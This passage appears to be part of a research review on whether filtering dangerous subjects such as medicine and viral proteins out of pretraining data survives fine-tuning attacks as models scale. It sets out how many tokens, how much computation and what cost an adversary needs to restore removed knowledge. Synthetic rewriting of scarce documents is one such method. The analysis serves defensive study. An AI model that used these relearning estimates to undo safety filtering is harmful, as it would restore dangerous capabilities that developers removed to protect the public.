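*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Each batch of training text produces a gradient, which is the adjustment to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that batch. When a batch contains a few examples of something rare, the model shifts slightly towards learning it, but hundreds of batches of ordinary text follow before the next rare example. In a small model, learning from the ordinary text changes the same weights and erases the shift. A large model has enough capacity for the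 common material, and the gradients from that material have become weak, so the shift survives and the next rare example can add to it.

To test this, the team trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary pretraining text mixed with examples of two made-up tasks. One was to compare tokens according to an arbitrary ranking, and the other was a form of clock arithmetic. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when the examples were rare. Models also learned less from 100 examples in every hundredth batch than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same, as one would expect if they were forgetting in between.

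The team then looked at the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text lined up with the direction that would teach the task, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they coincide. In the model with a billion parameters, the average was 0.00008, so ordinary text did not interfere with the task. In a model with 20 million parameters, it was 0.10, give or take 0.09, so ordinary text kept changing the weights that the task depended on.

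Huang and colleagues distinguish this from sample efficiency. A model that is only less sample-efficient catches up if it gets more data. They claim that a small model can fail to learn the rare part of its training data even with unlimited data, because it keeps overwriting what it learns. In a simplified version of the experiment, training for up to ten times longer didn't help. They note that developers can often teach a small model the missing task afterwards, so the model has room for it.

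During pretraining, a rare subject has to compete with everything else on the internet. Relearning by fine-tuning on the forget domain removes most of that competition, because the model sees little else, and this removes much of the reason for larger models to have an advantage. Some advantage may remain, since a rare fact still has to compete with the common features of the fine-tuning text. The mechanism seems more relevant to leaks through a filter, where a few stray documents are scattered among billions of others. If Huang and colleagues are right, a larger model would retain more of what leaks through.

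*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) offers theoretical support for the same conclusion. It splits a model's loss by how often each piece of knowledge occurs, to explain what a model gains from extra parameters. It also predicts that fine-tuning on instructions at first mostly teaches a model new forms of expression and leaves its stored knowledge unchanged. That fits the results for the filtered models, which matched their baselines on medical articles after about 60 excerpts but still couldn't answer medical questions.

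### Learning invented news

A cleaner test is to fine-tune models of different sizes on facts that none of them could have known. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 fictional but plausible news items, each with five multiple-choice questions about its consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*) · *y*, and one of its questions requires computing the addiplication of 3 and 4. The team fine-tuned six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

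Fine-tuning on the news items themselves worked badly at every model size, even though the models with 3 billion parameters or more could answer most of the questions when the item was in the prompt. The team got much better results by having a model write its own questions and answers about each item and then fine-tuning it on those.

With this second method, they plotted accuracy on the mathematics questions against the computation used in fine-tuning. The models with at least 3 billion parameters fell on roughly the same curve. A model ten times the size therefore reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the tokens. In the notation above, *a* is −1, so the larger model needs less text but just as much computation.

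Park and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and report it only for the mathematics items. Two details of the design could also affect the result. The team used one learning rate for all sizes, although the best rate may well change with size, as it did for the filtered medical models. Each model also trained on questions it had written itself, so the larger models may have had better study material. The team partly checked for this by training every model on the questions written by every other model. Stronger models trained on a weaker model's questions could outperform the weaker model, so the quality of the questions doesn't fully explain the result.

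### Has sample efficiency improved at all?

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that models have hardly become more efficient learners in the last few years and that most of their gains come from more and better data. A person hears and reads around 200 million tokens before adulthood, by Patel's estimate, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Developers also pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill. Patel points out that developers of open models trail the leaders by only about four months. He thinks this is because they can copy data through a competitor's public service, which they could not do with a secret training method.

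Patel accepts that larger models are more sample-efficient but argues that the effect has a ceiling. The argument uses the formula from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of compute-optimal training:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Size and data contribute to the loss separately, so no number of parameters can make up for a complete lack of data. In compute-optimal training, the size term is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all, and its data term could grow to fill the space without raising the loss. The amount of data would then fall by a factor of

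(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With DeepMind's published exponents, 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, this comes to 8.5, close to Patel's figure of about ten. Huang and colleagues quote 0.46 and 0.51 for the same law, which would give 4.3. Most of the benefit also comes from the first tenfold increase in size, which cuts the data needed by a factor of 3.7 with DeepMind's exponents. The next tenfold increase cuts it by a further factor of only 1.6.

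The ceiling in the Chinchilla formula may not apply to relearning, because the formula describes training from scratch. A larger model that already knows a lot can also save data by transferring what it knows, and the formula of Hernandez and colleagues has no such ceiling within the range they tested. If the ceiling did apply to relearning, the erosion argument would be much less worrying, because growth in model size could shrink the margin by only a limited amount.

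*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) similarly argues from experience in the field that better data has mattered far more than most changes to architecture or training. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and concluded that most pretraining progress came from data. But their largest run used only 10¹⁹ operations, slightly less than a single fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance*.

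Part of the disagreement comes from the word "efficiency". *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade, measured by the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A method that uses less computation per training step improves that figure without reducing the number of examples a model needs, so compute efficiency could have risen sharply while sample efficiency barely changed.

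Patel's evidence also leaves some room for doubt. The amount of data developers use is only an upper limit on what their models need, since a company that can buy another trillion tokens has little reason to test whether it could do without them. The comparison with people shows that models are poor learners, but not whether they are improving. Even if Patel is right, that wouldn't make today's relearning margins safe, because better pretraining data teaches a model more about subjects around the forget domain, which could help it relearn faster. Better data on the forget domain itself would help an adversary directly.

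### Learning from a small collection of text

Everyone in this dispute can agree that models learn badly from a small collection of specialised documents. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) say in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of different presentations of a fact to learn it. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, still calls learning from such collections "highly data-inefficient". This matters for relearning because text on a very dangerous subject may be hard to find.

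Yang, Band and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books, which totaled 1.3 million tokens. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 39.5% of the questions correctly before further training on the texts and 38.2% afterward.

The team then had GPT-4 list the main people, things and ideas in each document and discuss how two or three of them at a time were related. This turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. After training on the new text, Llama's accuracy rose to 56.2%. That was over 80% of the improvement it would have got from looking up passages while answering. Each doubling of the amount of synthetic text added about the same number of points to its accuracy.

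The team uses a simple model to explain why rewriting helps even though it adds no information that wasn't in the originals. Suppose one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C. A language model that trains on both passages may memorise the two links and never connect A with C. If a synthetic text discusses A and C together, the language model can memorise that link too. On this account, progress is steady at first, then slows to the logarithmic pace and finally levels off once the synthetic text contains everything that follows from the originals. This also explains why variety matters. Accuracy rose much more slowly when the team only paraphrased the documents repeatedly.

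Most of the benefit seems to come from the rewriting itself rather than from GPT-4's knowledge. When the team replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, accuracy was lower overall, but it rose with the amount of synthetic text at the same rate as it had with GPT-4. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tested rewriting in pretraining, using a rewriter that was the same size as the learner and had trained only on the original text. The learner still beat the best model trained on the originals alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters.

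Larger models may also benefit more from rewritten text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) compares models with 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 200 million tokens of real text, with and without synthetic additions. For all three ways of producing the additions, they reduced loss by at least 0.06 nats more in the larger model. Plain rephrasing helped only once the models were large enough. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but the results are consistent with the first premise of the erosion argument.

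Training on synthetic text can reduce the amount of original text needed, but it takes more computation. Training Llama on the 455 million tokens twice took about 700 times the computation of a single pass through the original documents. At the price assumed earlier, $3.30 per 10¹⁸ operations, that computation costs about $150, plus the cost of producing the text. So a relearning margin measured in training tokens might look large even if those tokens were produced from little original text. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that collecting the material was by far the most expensive part of relearning, and rewriting could reduce that expense. *SPA* (2026), another study of the same technique, treats it as a general way to teach a model from scarce text without knowing in advance what questions the model will be asked.

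It is less clear how well this would work for a difficult technical subject. The documents in the main experiment were mostly fiction and journalism. About half of the 150 synthetic sentences the team checked made factual claims, and nearly all of those claims were correct. But the team warns that a model writing about something like a complex research paper might make more things up. A model that lacks knowledge of the subject would presumably be especially prone to this.

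### Speed alone

The reply to the erosion argument treats relearning as closing a gap at some speed. Most of the figures above give the amount of data a model needs to reach some target, which depends on where the model starts as well as how fast it learns.

| Source | What the models learned | Increase in size | Fall in data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Web text, from scratch | 10-fold | 2- to 12-fold, depending on the target |
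| Chinchilla formula | Web text, from scratch | 10-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Christoph and colleagues | Facts in Wikipedia (Llama models) | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Python, after pretraining on English | 10-fold | About 130-fold |
| Park and colleagues | Invented mathematics, by fine-tuning | 10-fold | About 10-fold |

The 130-fold saving, the largest figure, is the least useful measure of learning speed because it reflects a better starting point at least as much as faster learning. Hernandez and colleagues extended their formula down to a single character of fine-tuning data, where a model the size of GPT-3 already performs as if it had trained on 370 million characters of Python. That performance comes from pretraining, since the model has learned practically nothing from fine-tuning. By the same formula, a model with a billion parameters has 2.4 times the head start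 of one with 100 million.

Models start closer to equal when they train from scratch or learn invented news, which none of them can have seen before. In those studies, the gain ranged from twofold to about twelvefold for ten times the parameters. But the invented-news result comes from fine-tuning on a handful of short definitions, and the other studies didn't test fine-tuning. None of the studies in the table removed a subject from a model and then retaught it.

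In the simplest version of the reply (T = G / v), if learning speed rises between twofold and twelvefold, the filtering gap must widen by the same factor to keep the margin in tokens constant. If fine-tuning slows down as the model catches up, the gap would have to widen by much more.

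## Filtered language models retrained at increasing size

Two teams have filtered language models of several sizes and then tried to teach them the missing subject. Both found that filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered baselines. Rathi and Radford found that larger models catch up after retraining that amounts to a smaller share of their pretraining, which seems to suggest weaker protection. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found that a fixed amount of text restores less of the missing subject in a larger model, which seems to suggest stronger protection. Both findings can be true because both teams increased the pretraining data along with the model. Neither shows that larger models need far fewer tokens to match their unfiltered baselines.

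### Three ways to leave out medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. The largest model read about 36 billion tokens. At each size, they trained one unfiltered baseline and three filtered models, each using a different method of removing medical content.

Document filtering, which drops every page that a classifier labels as medical, is imprecise. The classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so the filter removed the other half unnecessarily. Many of the pages it kept still contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all pages had none.

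Loss masking keeps every page, but training ignores the model's predictions of medical tokens. If a page about sailors mentions scurvy, the model can use the word to predict what comes next, but it isn't trained to predict "scurvy" itself. It may still learn something about the word from its surroundings. Token removal prevents this by replacing each medical token with a placeholder, which leaves gaps in the text.

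At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, except that the two token-level methods slightly lowered biology scores. On open-ended health questions, models trained with token-level filtering gave correct answers at most about a tenth as often as the baseline. For example, when asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline named contaminated food, while the loss-masked model named bullying, peer pressure and social media.

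### Compute slowdown

Differences in loss are hard to interpret. As *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out, lowering a model's loss from 10 to 9 takes much less computation than lowering it from 3 to 2. The study therefore converted each loss into the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach it, using a curve fitted to the losses of four unfiltered models. These models had 34 million to 254 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia.

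Rathi and Radford use a version of this method to calculate the compute slowdown, which is a filtered model's training compute divided by that of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. The token-removal model was therefore about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, roughly an eightieth of its size.

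The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain. Training compute rises only about 900-fold across the main range of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, so a 7,000-fold slowdown implies that the matching unfiltered model is smaller than any in that range. The team's list of models includes one with 13 million parameters and two layers, which is probably too small to show much about how language models learn medicine. It is safer to conclude that the slowdown was more than 900-fold.

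The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. The reason is that medical loss fell more slowly with compute in the filtered models than in the baselines. Suppose the losses follow

unfiltered: L = a · C^−α

filtered: L = b · C^−β

where *C* is training compute and β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives, for a filtered model trained with compute *C*,

slowdown = (b / a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

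So the slowdown rises as a power of compute. If β were half of α, a hundred times the compute would raise the slowdown tenfold.

This trend depends on a good classifier and on filtering from the start. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens in the training data for models with up to 521 million parameters, and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. They also warn that text the filter misses could reverse the trend in much larger models.

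### A larger slowdown can hide a constant gap

A growing slowdown doesn't prove that the filtering gap is widening in nats, which is the gap that fine-tuning has to close. Suppose that unfiltered loss falls as C^−0.05, and that the filtered model is 0.4 nats behind its baseline at both of two sizes. If the baseline's loss is 3.0 at the smaller size, the slowdown is

(3.4 / 3.0)^(1/0.05) ≈ 12

If the baseline's loss is 2.5 at the larger size, the slowdown is

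(2.9 / 2.5)^(1/0.05) ≈ 19

The slowdown has risen by more than half even though the gap in loss has not changed. As loss falls, each further reduction takes more compute, so the same difference in nats corresponds to a larger ratio of compute.

Glarou and Jaggi, who built on the same medical setup, found some evidence that this matters. With document filtering, the gap in loss on correct medical answers was between 1.2 and 1.4 at all four sizes, with no clear trend. With token removal, it grew from 2.4 at 113 million parameters to 3.0 at about a billion. They used a slightly stricter token filter on the largest model, but the gap was already growing across the smaller models. So the evidence for a widening gap in loss is better for token removal than for document filtering, which O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*.

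### Relearning medicine

To test how well the filtering withstood retraining, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed papers matched the unfiltered baseline's. For each model, they searched for the learning rate that reached that loss in the fewest steps. The best rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.001 and showed no trend with model size.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) report the result as a share of pretraining compute. For every method, this share fell as the models grew. It was below 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, which is fewer than 2.4 million tokens, or about 60 training steps, for the model with 61 million parameters.

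A fall in fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining tokens is weak evidence that larger models relearn faster. The largest model was pretrained on 30 times as many tokens as the smallest, so it needed fewer fine-tuning tokens only if its share was less than a thirtieth of the smallest model's.

Comparing methods is more informative, because models of the same size had the same amount of pretraining and the choice of unit cancels out. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs a finished model's internal activity on forget-domain text. The share fell faster with size for RMU than for any of the filters, so RMU did become less robust relative to filtering as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an adversary would need 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo RMU, 3 times as many for loss masking and 13 times as many for token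 removal.

These figures also show that the starting gap only loosely predicts how much training relearning takes. The slowdown for token removal was over 230 times that for document filtering, but undoing token removal took only about nine times as many tokens. The mismatch is even clearer for RMU. In one comparison, the RMU model began fine-tuning with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of the token-removal model and close to the 11.5 it would score by guessing at random from its vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Yet its loss dropped steeply within a couple of training steps. RMU was the easiest method to undo, although a ranking by starting gap would have rated it the safest.

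Glarou and Jaggi report the absolute token counts for a similar experiment. The table below shows their figures for token removal. The first three columns come from their results, and the last is calculated from a ratio of about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Gap on medical answers | Fine-tuning tokens to match the baseline | Per million pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
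| 113 million | 2.39 | 0.16 million | 71 |
| 224 million | 2.47 | 0.18 million | 40 |
| 521 million | 2.61 | 0.18 million | 17 |
| 1,030 million | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 11 |

A single paper can therefore report both that filtering gets stronger with scale and that relearning takes proportionally less training. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap grows by about a quarter and the share falls by a factor of six. Relearning takes about 40% more tokens, so by that measure the relearning margin grew slightly.

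The rise in tokens is weak evidence, though. It amounts to less than two training steps, the team pretrained each model only once, and most of the rise comes at the largest size, where the filter was stricter. With document filtering, the number of tokens fell slightly over the same range. The results from the two methods suggest that the number of tokens needed to match the baseline's loss on medical papers barely depends on model size, at least up to a billion parameters.

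Glarou and Jaggi also found a much smaller advantage for token removal than Rathi and Radford did. At Glarou and Jaggi's largest model size, token removal needed about twice as many tokens as document filtering, compared with about nine times as many in Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models. Model size could explain some of the difference, but the teams also used different optimizers, and Glarou and Jaggi chose how much text to filter so that the models' general performance would be comparable. The exact ratios may not carry over to other models, even in the same forget domain.

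### The same half a million tokens at every size

Roland and colleagues gave every model the same small amount of text and measured how much it recovered, not how long recovery took. Their main aim was to test a training method that confines each sensitive subject to a detachable part of the network, so that a developer could switch that part on only for trusted users. They used filtered models as the standard for this method to match, and trained them in seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest set of filtered language models in either study.

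About 99% of the training data was general web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The other 1% was split equally among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The filtered models in the scaling experiment were trained on virology but not on the other three subjects. The general data included scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a model couldn't do worse just because its training data lacked that format.

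They score models with a compute ratio, which is similar to an upside-down compute slowdown. During the baseline's training, they measure its loss on each subject about 100 times and fit a curve

L = A · (s + s₀)^−α

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants. They then use the curve to find the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the filtered model. The compute ratio is that step divided by the step that matches the baseline's final loss. A ratio of 1 means that the two models are equally good at the subject, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the filtered model is only as good as its baseline was halfway through training.

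A ratio of 0.5 is therefore a twofold slowdown, but the two measures use different comparisons. Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with smaller, fully trained models, while Roland and colleagues compare one with a partly trained model of the same size. Roland and colleagues also found far smaller slowdowns. At 200 million parameters, two methods whose results are close to filtering's had ratios of 0.6 to 0.7 on the removed subjects, or slowdowns of about 1.5 times. This is probably partly because each removed subject made up only 0.25% of the baseline's training data, so the baseline had only a small advantage on that subject to begin with. In the medical experiments, nearly a fifth of the web pages were medical.

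The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, so the larger filtered models were further behind. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 512 passages (about 0.5 million tokens) from each removed subject. They repeated the passages up to 200 times and kept the version of the model with the lowest loss on other text from the same subject. This experiment limits text rather than computation, so it represents an adversary with few documents and plenty of time.

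In small models, fine-tuning reversed much of the effect of filtering. It helped less as models grew, until the ratio after fine-tuning was close to the ratio before it. Roland and colleagues say this is partly expected, because 0.5 million tokens is a smaller fraction of the training data for larger models. The figures below are calculated from the size of their datasets.

| Parameters | Text on each removed subject in the baseline's training | Fine-tuning text as a share of it |
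|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 200 million | 10 million tokens | 5% |
| 800 million | 40 million tokens | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 101 million tokens | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 249 million tokens | 0.2% |

The smallest filtered model was trained on about a fifth as much text on the subject as its baseline, and the largest on 1/500 as much. To make up the same proportion of the difference, the largest model would have had to learn roughly a hundred times as much from each token. In the studies of training from scratch and of invented news, the data needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 12 for every tenfold increase in model size. A hundredfold increase in size would therefore reduce it by a factor of between 4 and about 150, and only the very top of that range would have been enough.

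The result is still useful, because if larger models needed much less text to match their baselines, a fixed amount should have taken them further towards that target. Suppose a small model needs 2 million tokens to catch up, and a model a hundred times larger, with a hundred times the pretraining data, needs 10 million. The share of pretraining needed would fall 20-fold, which would seem to show weaker protection. But 0.5 million tokens would supply a quarter of what the small model needs and only a twentieth of what the large one needs, which would seem to show stronger protection. If the larger model needed only 1 million tokens, the share would fall even further, but the same 0.5 million tokens would supply half of what it needs. The trend that Roland and colleagues found fits the 10-million-token case much better.

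There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on this trend. The compute ratio can fall, and the slowdown can rise, even when the gap in nats stays the same. The team ran the experiment three times for the smaller models but only once each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so there is no measure of chance variation at the sizes that matter most. They also changed how they mixed data within each training step for the 5-billion-parameter models. A similar change at 200 million parameters moved the ratios on removed subjects by at most 0.01, so it probably doesn't explain the trend.

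The learning rate is a bigger concern. Roland and colleagues always set it to a quarter of the highest rate used in pretraining, so it fell fourfold from the smallest model to the largest. Rathi and Radford searched for the best rate at each size and found no such decline. If the rate was too low for the larger models, they would have looked more resistant than they were. Repeating the text up to 200 times would partly make up for a low rate, but nobody has checked by how much.

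### Why the gap widens

Roland and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculation. A small model improves on almost any kind of text mainly by learning how language works in general, including grammar, common words and the usual shape of a paragraph. A filtered model can learn all of that from the text it still has, so it stays close to its baseline. A larger model soon learns these basics, and more of its further improvement on cybersecurity papers has to come from learning about cybersecurity. A filtered model can't improve in this way, because that knowledge is in the papers removed from its training data.

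The medical models show what a model can still do when it has only the general part of language. When the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal was asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it replied that "a cold is characterized by a lack of heat" and gave temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The answer is grammatical and has the right structure, with a definition followed by a comparison. A measure that rewarded grammar and structure would score this model fairly close to its baseline.

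Losses on individual words support the same conclusion. Roland and colleagues measured how much filtering raised the model's loss on each token of a sentence about how herpes viruses lie dormant. The increase was large for "latency" and "viral" and close to zero for ordinary words. They chose their example sentences to illustrate the point, so the examples don't test it, but they do show which words a filtered model predicts less well.

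Marosi and Antal measured something similar in chess, where the rules define exactly what a model should know. They trained models to predict the next move in recorded games. When training some of the models, they ignored predictions made while a player was in check, much as loss masking ignores medical tokens. They measured the odds each model gave to a legal way out of check and compared them with those from a fully trained model at the same level of general play.

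Early in training, when both models were poor at predicting moves, the masked model's odds were about 13% of the fully trained model's. Later, when both were much better at chess, that figure had fallen to about 1.4%. The masked model kept learning from the rest of the game, but the fully trained model improved much faster on the positions that only it was trained on.

In chess, the gap widened as models got better at everything else, and their size made no clear difference to this pattern. Larger models had a wider gap only because they improved more. If the same is true of language, the gap could also widen in models that improve without growing, for example because their developers have found better data.

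The two filtering studies can't separate these causes, because their larger baselines were also trained on more text about the removed subjects. From the smallest baseline to the largest, the amount of that text increased 30-fold in the medical experiments and about 100-fold in those of Roland and colleagues.

### A wider gap and a lower cost

The explanation for the widening gap implies that as a filtered model improves on related subjects, it falls further behind its own baseline but also gets closer to any fixed level of ability. Marosi and Antal argue that this one process causes both trends in the medical experiments.

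They tested this by adding the missing check positions to their chess models' training at different points and counting the tokens each model then needed to reach the same set level of skill. Starting from the most advanced point in each training run, a model needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new model of the same size would have needed. The further a model had progressed before the positions were added, the fewer tokens it needed.

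The measure of general progress was how well a fully trained model would have played out of check at the same point. Once that model would have reached the set level, each further 2.7-fold rise in its odds cut the number of tokens needed for relearning about tenfold. The reduction was also about tenfold for facts and grammar in ordinary web text, and about fourfold for strings of symbols that describe molecules. So as general progress increases, relearning a fixed level of skill takes fewer tokens in absolute terms as well as in proportion.

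What the masked chess models already knew helps explain why. When a player had more than one legal reply to a check, a masked model with 64 million parameters gave the highest probability to the player's actual reply in 64% of cases, compared with 68% for a fully trained model. Its main failing was giving about half of its total probability to moves that would have been fine if the king had not been in danger. It had therefore already learned which moves were good, and mostly had to learn when they were forbidden.

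Marosi and Antal also checked whether the models had become faster learners in general. They made a scrambled version of the rule for escaping check, in which each move stood for a different one. A new model learned the scrambled rule about as quickly as the real one, but a model that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. So some of the saving came from knowledge useful for the missing skill in particular, rather than from better sample efficiency.

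This suggests a different version of the erosion argument, for an adversary with a fixed target. A better model may need less retraining to reach that target because it has less left to learn, even if it learns no more from each token. Rathi and Radford used moving targets, as did Roland and colleagues, so their results don't test this version.

It is uncertain how far the chess result applies to dangerous knowledge, because in most of these experiments the model could still read the positions it wasn't trained to predict. That gave it more information than a model would have if its developer had removed the documents. Marosi and Antal partly addressed this by training some models only on games in which no check ever occurs. Those models still ranked the replies to a first check nearly as well as fully trained models did. They also filtered most of the documents about the programming language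 Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, which then regained knowledge of Rust in much the same way.

But a chess player who has never been in check can work out much about it from how the pieces move, and a programmer who knows other languages already understands most of what Rust does. A subject made up of isolated facts is harder to infer from related knowledge. If the dangerous part of a subject is an experimental detail that nobody could guess from general biology, learning more about other things would help a filtered model less in working it out.

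## Filtered protein models: faster learning against a larger gap

Maiwald and colleagues tested the erosion argument directly, on models that work with proteins instead of text. They expected larger filtered models to need fewer tokens to recover, but concluded that they needed more. The larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind their unfiltered baselines, and the wider gap outweighed the faster learning. The published figures clearly support this up to 650 million parameters. Between 650 million and 3 billion, recovery took more computation, but on the main test it is unclear whether it took more tokens.

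### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. In the type used here, the training program hides about 15% of the letters in each protein, and the model predicts them from the letters on both sides. To do this well, it has to learn which amino acids tend to appear together and which substitutions a protein can tolerate. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or which parts of the chain touch once it has folded.

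The same abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering has been their main safeguard. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Other researchers later showed that fine-tuning on viral genomes improves some of Evo 2's abilities. But they had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

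### Five sizes and four filters

Maiwald and colleagues published their study in October 2026 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. They trained filtered models and unfiltered baselines at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens from UniRef50, a public database that groups similar proteins and keeps one representative of each group.

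The team tried four filters, and each one removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| What the filter removes | Share of sequences |
|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect any eukaryote | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins, and non-viral proteins that resemble them | 4.8% |

Even the broadest filter changed the loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.006 nats at any model size. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models with only the two broadest filters.

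They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 viral sequences, for up to 1.3 billion tokens. A model counted as recovered at the first check where it matched or beat the unfiltered baseline of its own size, so the threshold varied with model size. For the broadest filter, fine-tuning restored only the viral sequences, which were 18% of what that filter had removed. No sequence was longer than 1,024 tokens, so the whole set holds at most 445 million tokens, and a full run went through it at least about three times. The token counts therefore measure the amount of training and don't show how few different sequences an adversary would need.

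The team measured recovery in two main ways. The first was the model's loss on viral proteins held back from training. For the second, the model ranked mutations by how well a protein would tolerate them, and the team compared this ranking with laboratory measurements. On the second test, a score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

### The gap and the cost of closing it

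The table below covers models trained with the broadest filter. The gap is an average over all the held-out viral proteins. The other columns show what it took to recover on one group of them, proteins from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and from unclassified viruses. The computation figures come from the team and are in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations). The token counts are calculated from the number of fine-tuning steps at each check, and the costs use the earlier price of $3.30 per exaFLOP.

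| Parameters | Gap (nats) | Tokens to recover | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.007 | Under 131 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.020 | Under 131 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.086 | 262–393 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.161 | 918–1,049 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.259 | 786–1,311 million | 14–24 | $47–79 |

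The gap grew about 40-fold from the smallest model to the largest, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size on viral proteins than the filtered ones did. The mutation test shows the same pattern. With the filter that removes only viral proteins, increasing model size improved the filtered models about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and 99% as much on other proteins.

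The two broadest filters differ only in whether they remove non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, so comparing them gives some evidence about leaks. Leaving those proteins in the training data narrowed the gap by 14% at 150 million parameters, 22% at 650 million and 33% at 3 billion. So the larger models made better use of related material that a filter lets through, as people who worry about leaks would predict. The gap still grew with model size under both filters.

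### Did the number of tokens rise?

Between 35 million and 650 million parameters, the number of tokens needed to recover rose at least sevenfold, from under 131 million to over 918 million. Infrequent checks can't explain an increase that large, so larger models don't always need less data to relearn a subject.

The step from 650 million to 3 billion parameters is less clear. The team checked the largest model's loss only four times during fine-tuning, so the range for how many tokens it needed is wide and contains the entire range for the 650-million-parameter model. The largest model could have needed anywhere from a quarter fewer tokens than the 650-million-parameter model to over 40% more. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the two models' ranges for computation don't overlap, but each token takes 4.1 times as much computation at the larger size, so those ranges would not have overlapped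 even if both models had needed the same number of tokens.

The mutation test gives slightly better evidence of a rise. The 650-million-parameter model recovered after 131 to 262 million tokens, and the largest model after 262 to 393 million. The ranges meet at 262 million, so the real difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly threefold.

However, a difference of one checkpoint is weak evidence. The team repeated the fine-tuning without retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. This removed about 3% of the sequences, none of them from phages, but the 650-million-parameter model recovered on the phage group one checkpoint earlier, after 786 to 918 million tokens. The team pretrained each model only once, so nobody knows how much these numbers would vary between otherwise identical models.

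The higher token counts may also be overstated because the team used one learning rate for fine-tuning at every size and lowered it steadily over the 5,000 steps of a full run. By the time the 650-million-parameter model recovered on the phage group, the rate had fallen to about a third of its peak. An adversary who planned a shorter run, or searched for a better rate, could probably have finished sooner. A better schedule might have helped the larger models most, because they took longer to recover, so the token count might have risen less with model size.

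The trend makes little difference in dollar terms at these sizes. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost less than $80. This figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, a reasonable omission for viral proteins because most of the data is public.

### Recovery beyond the loss

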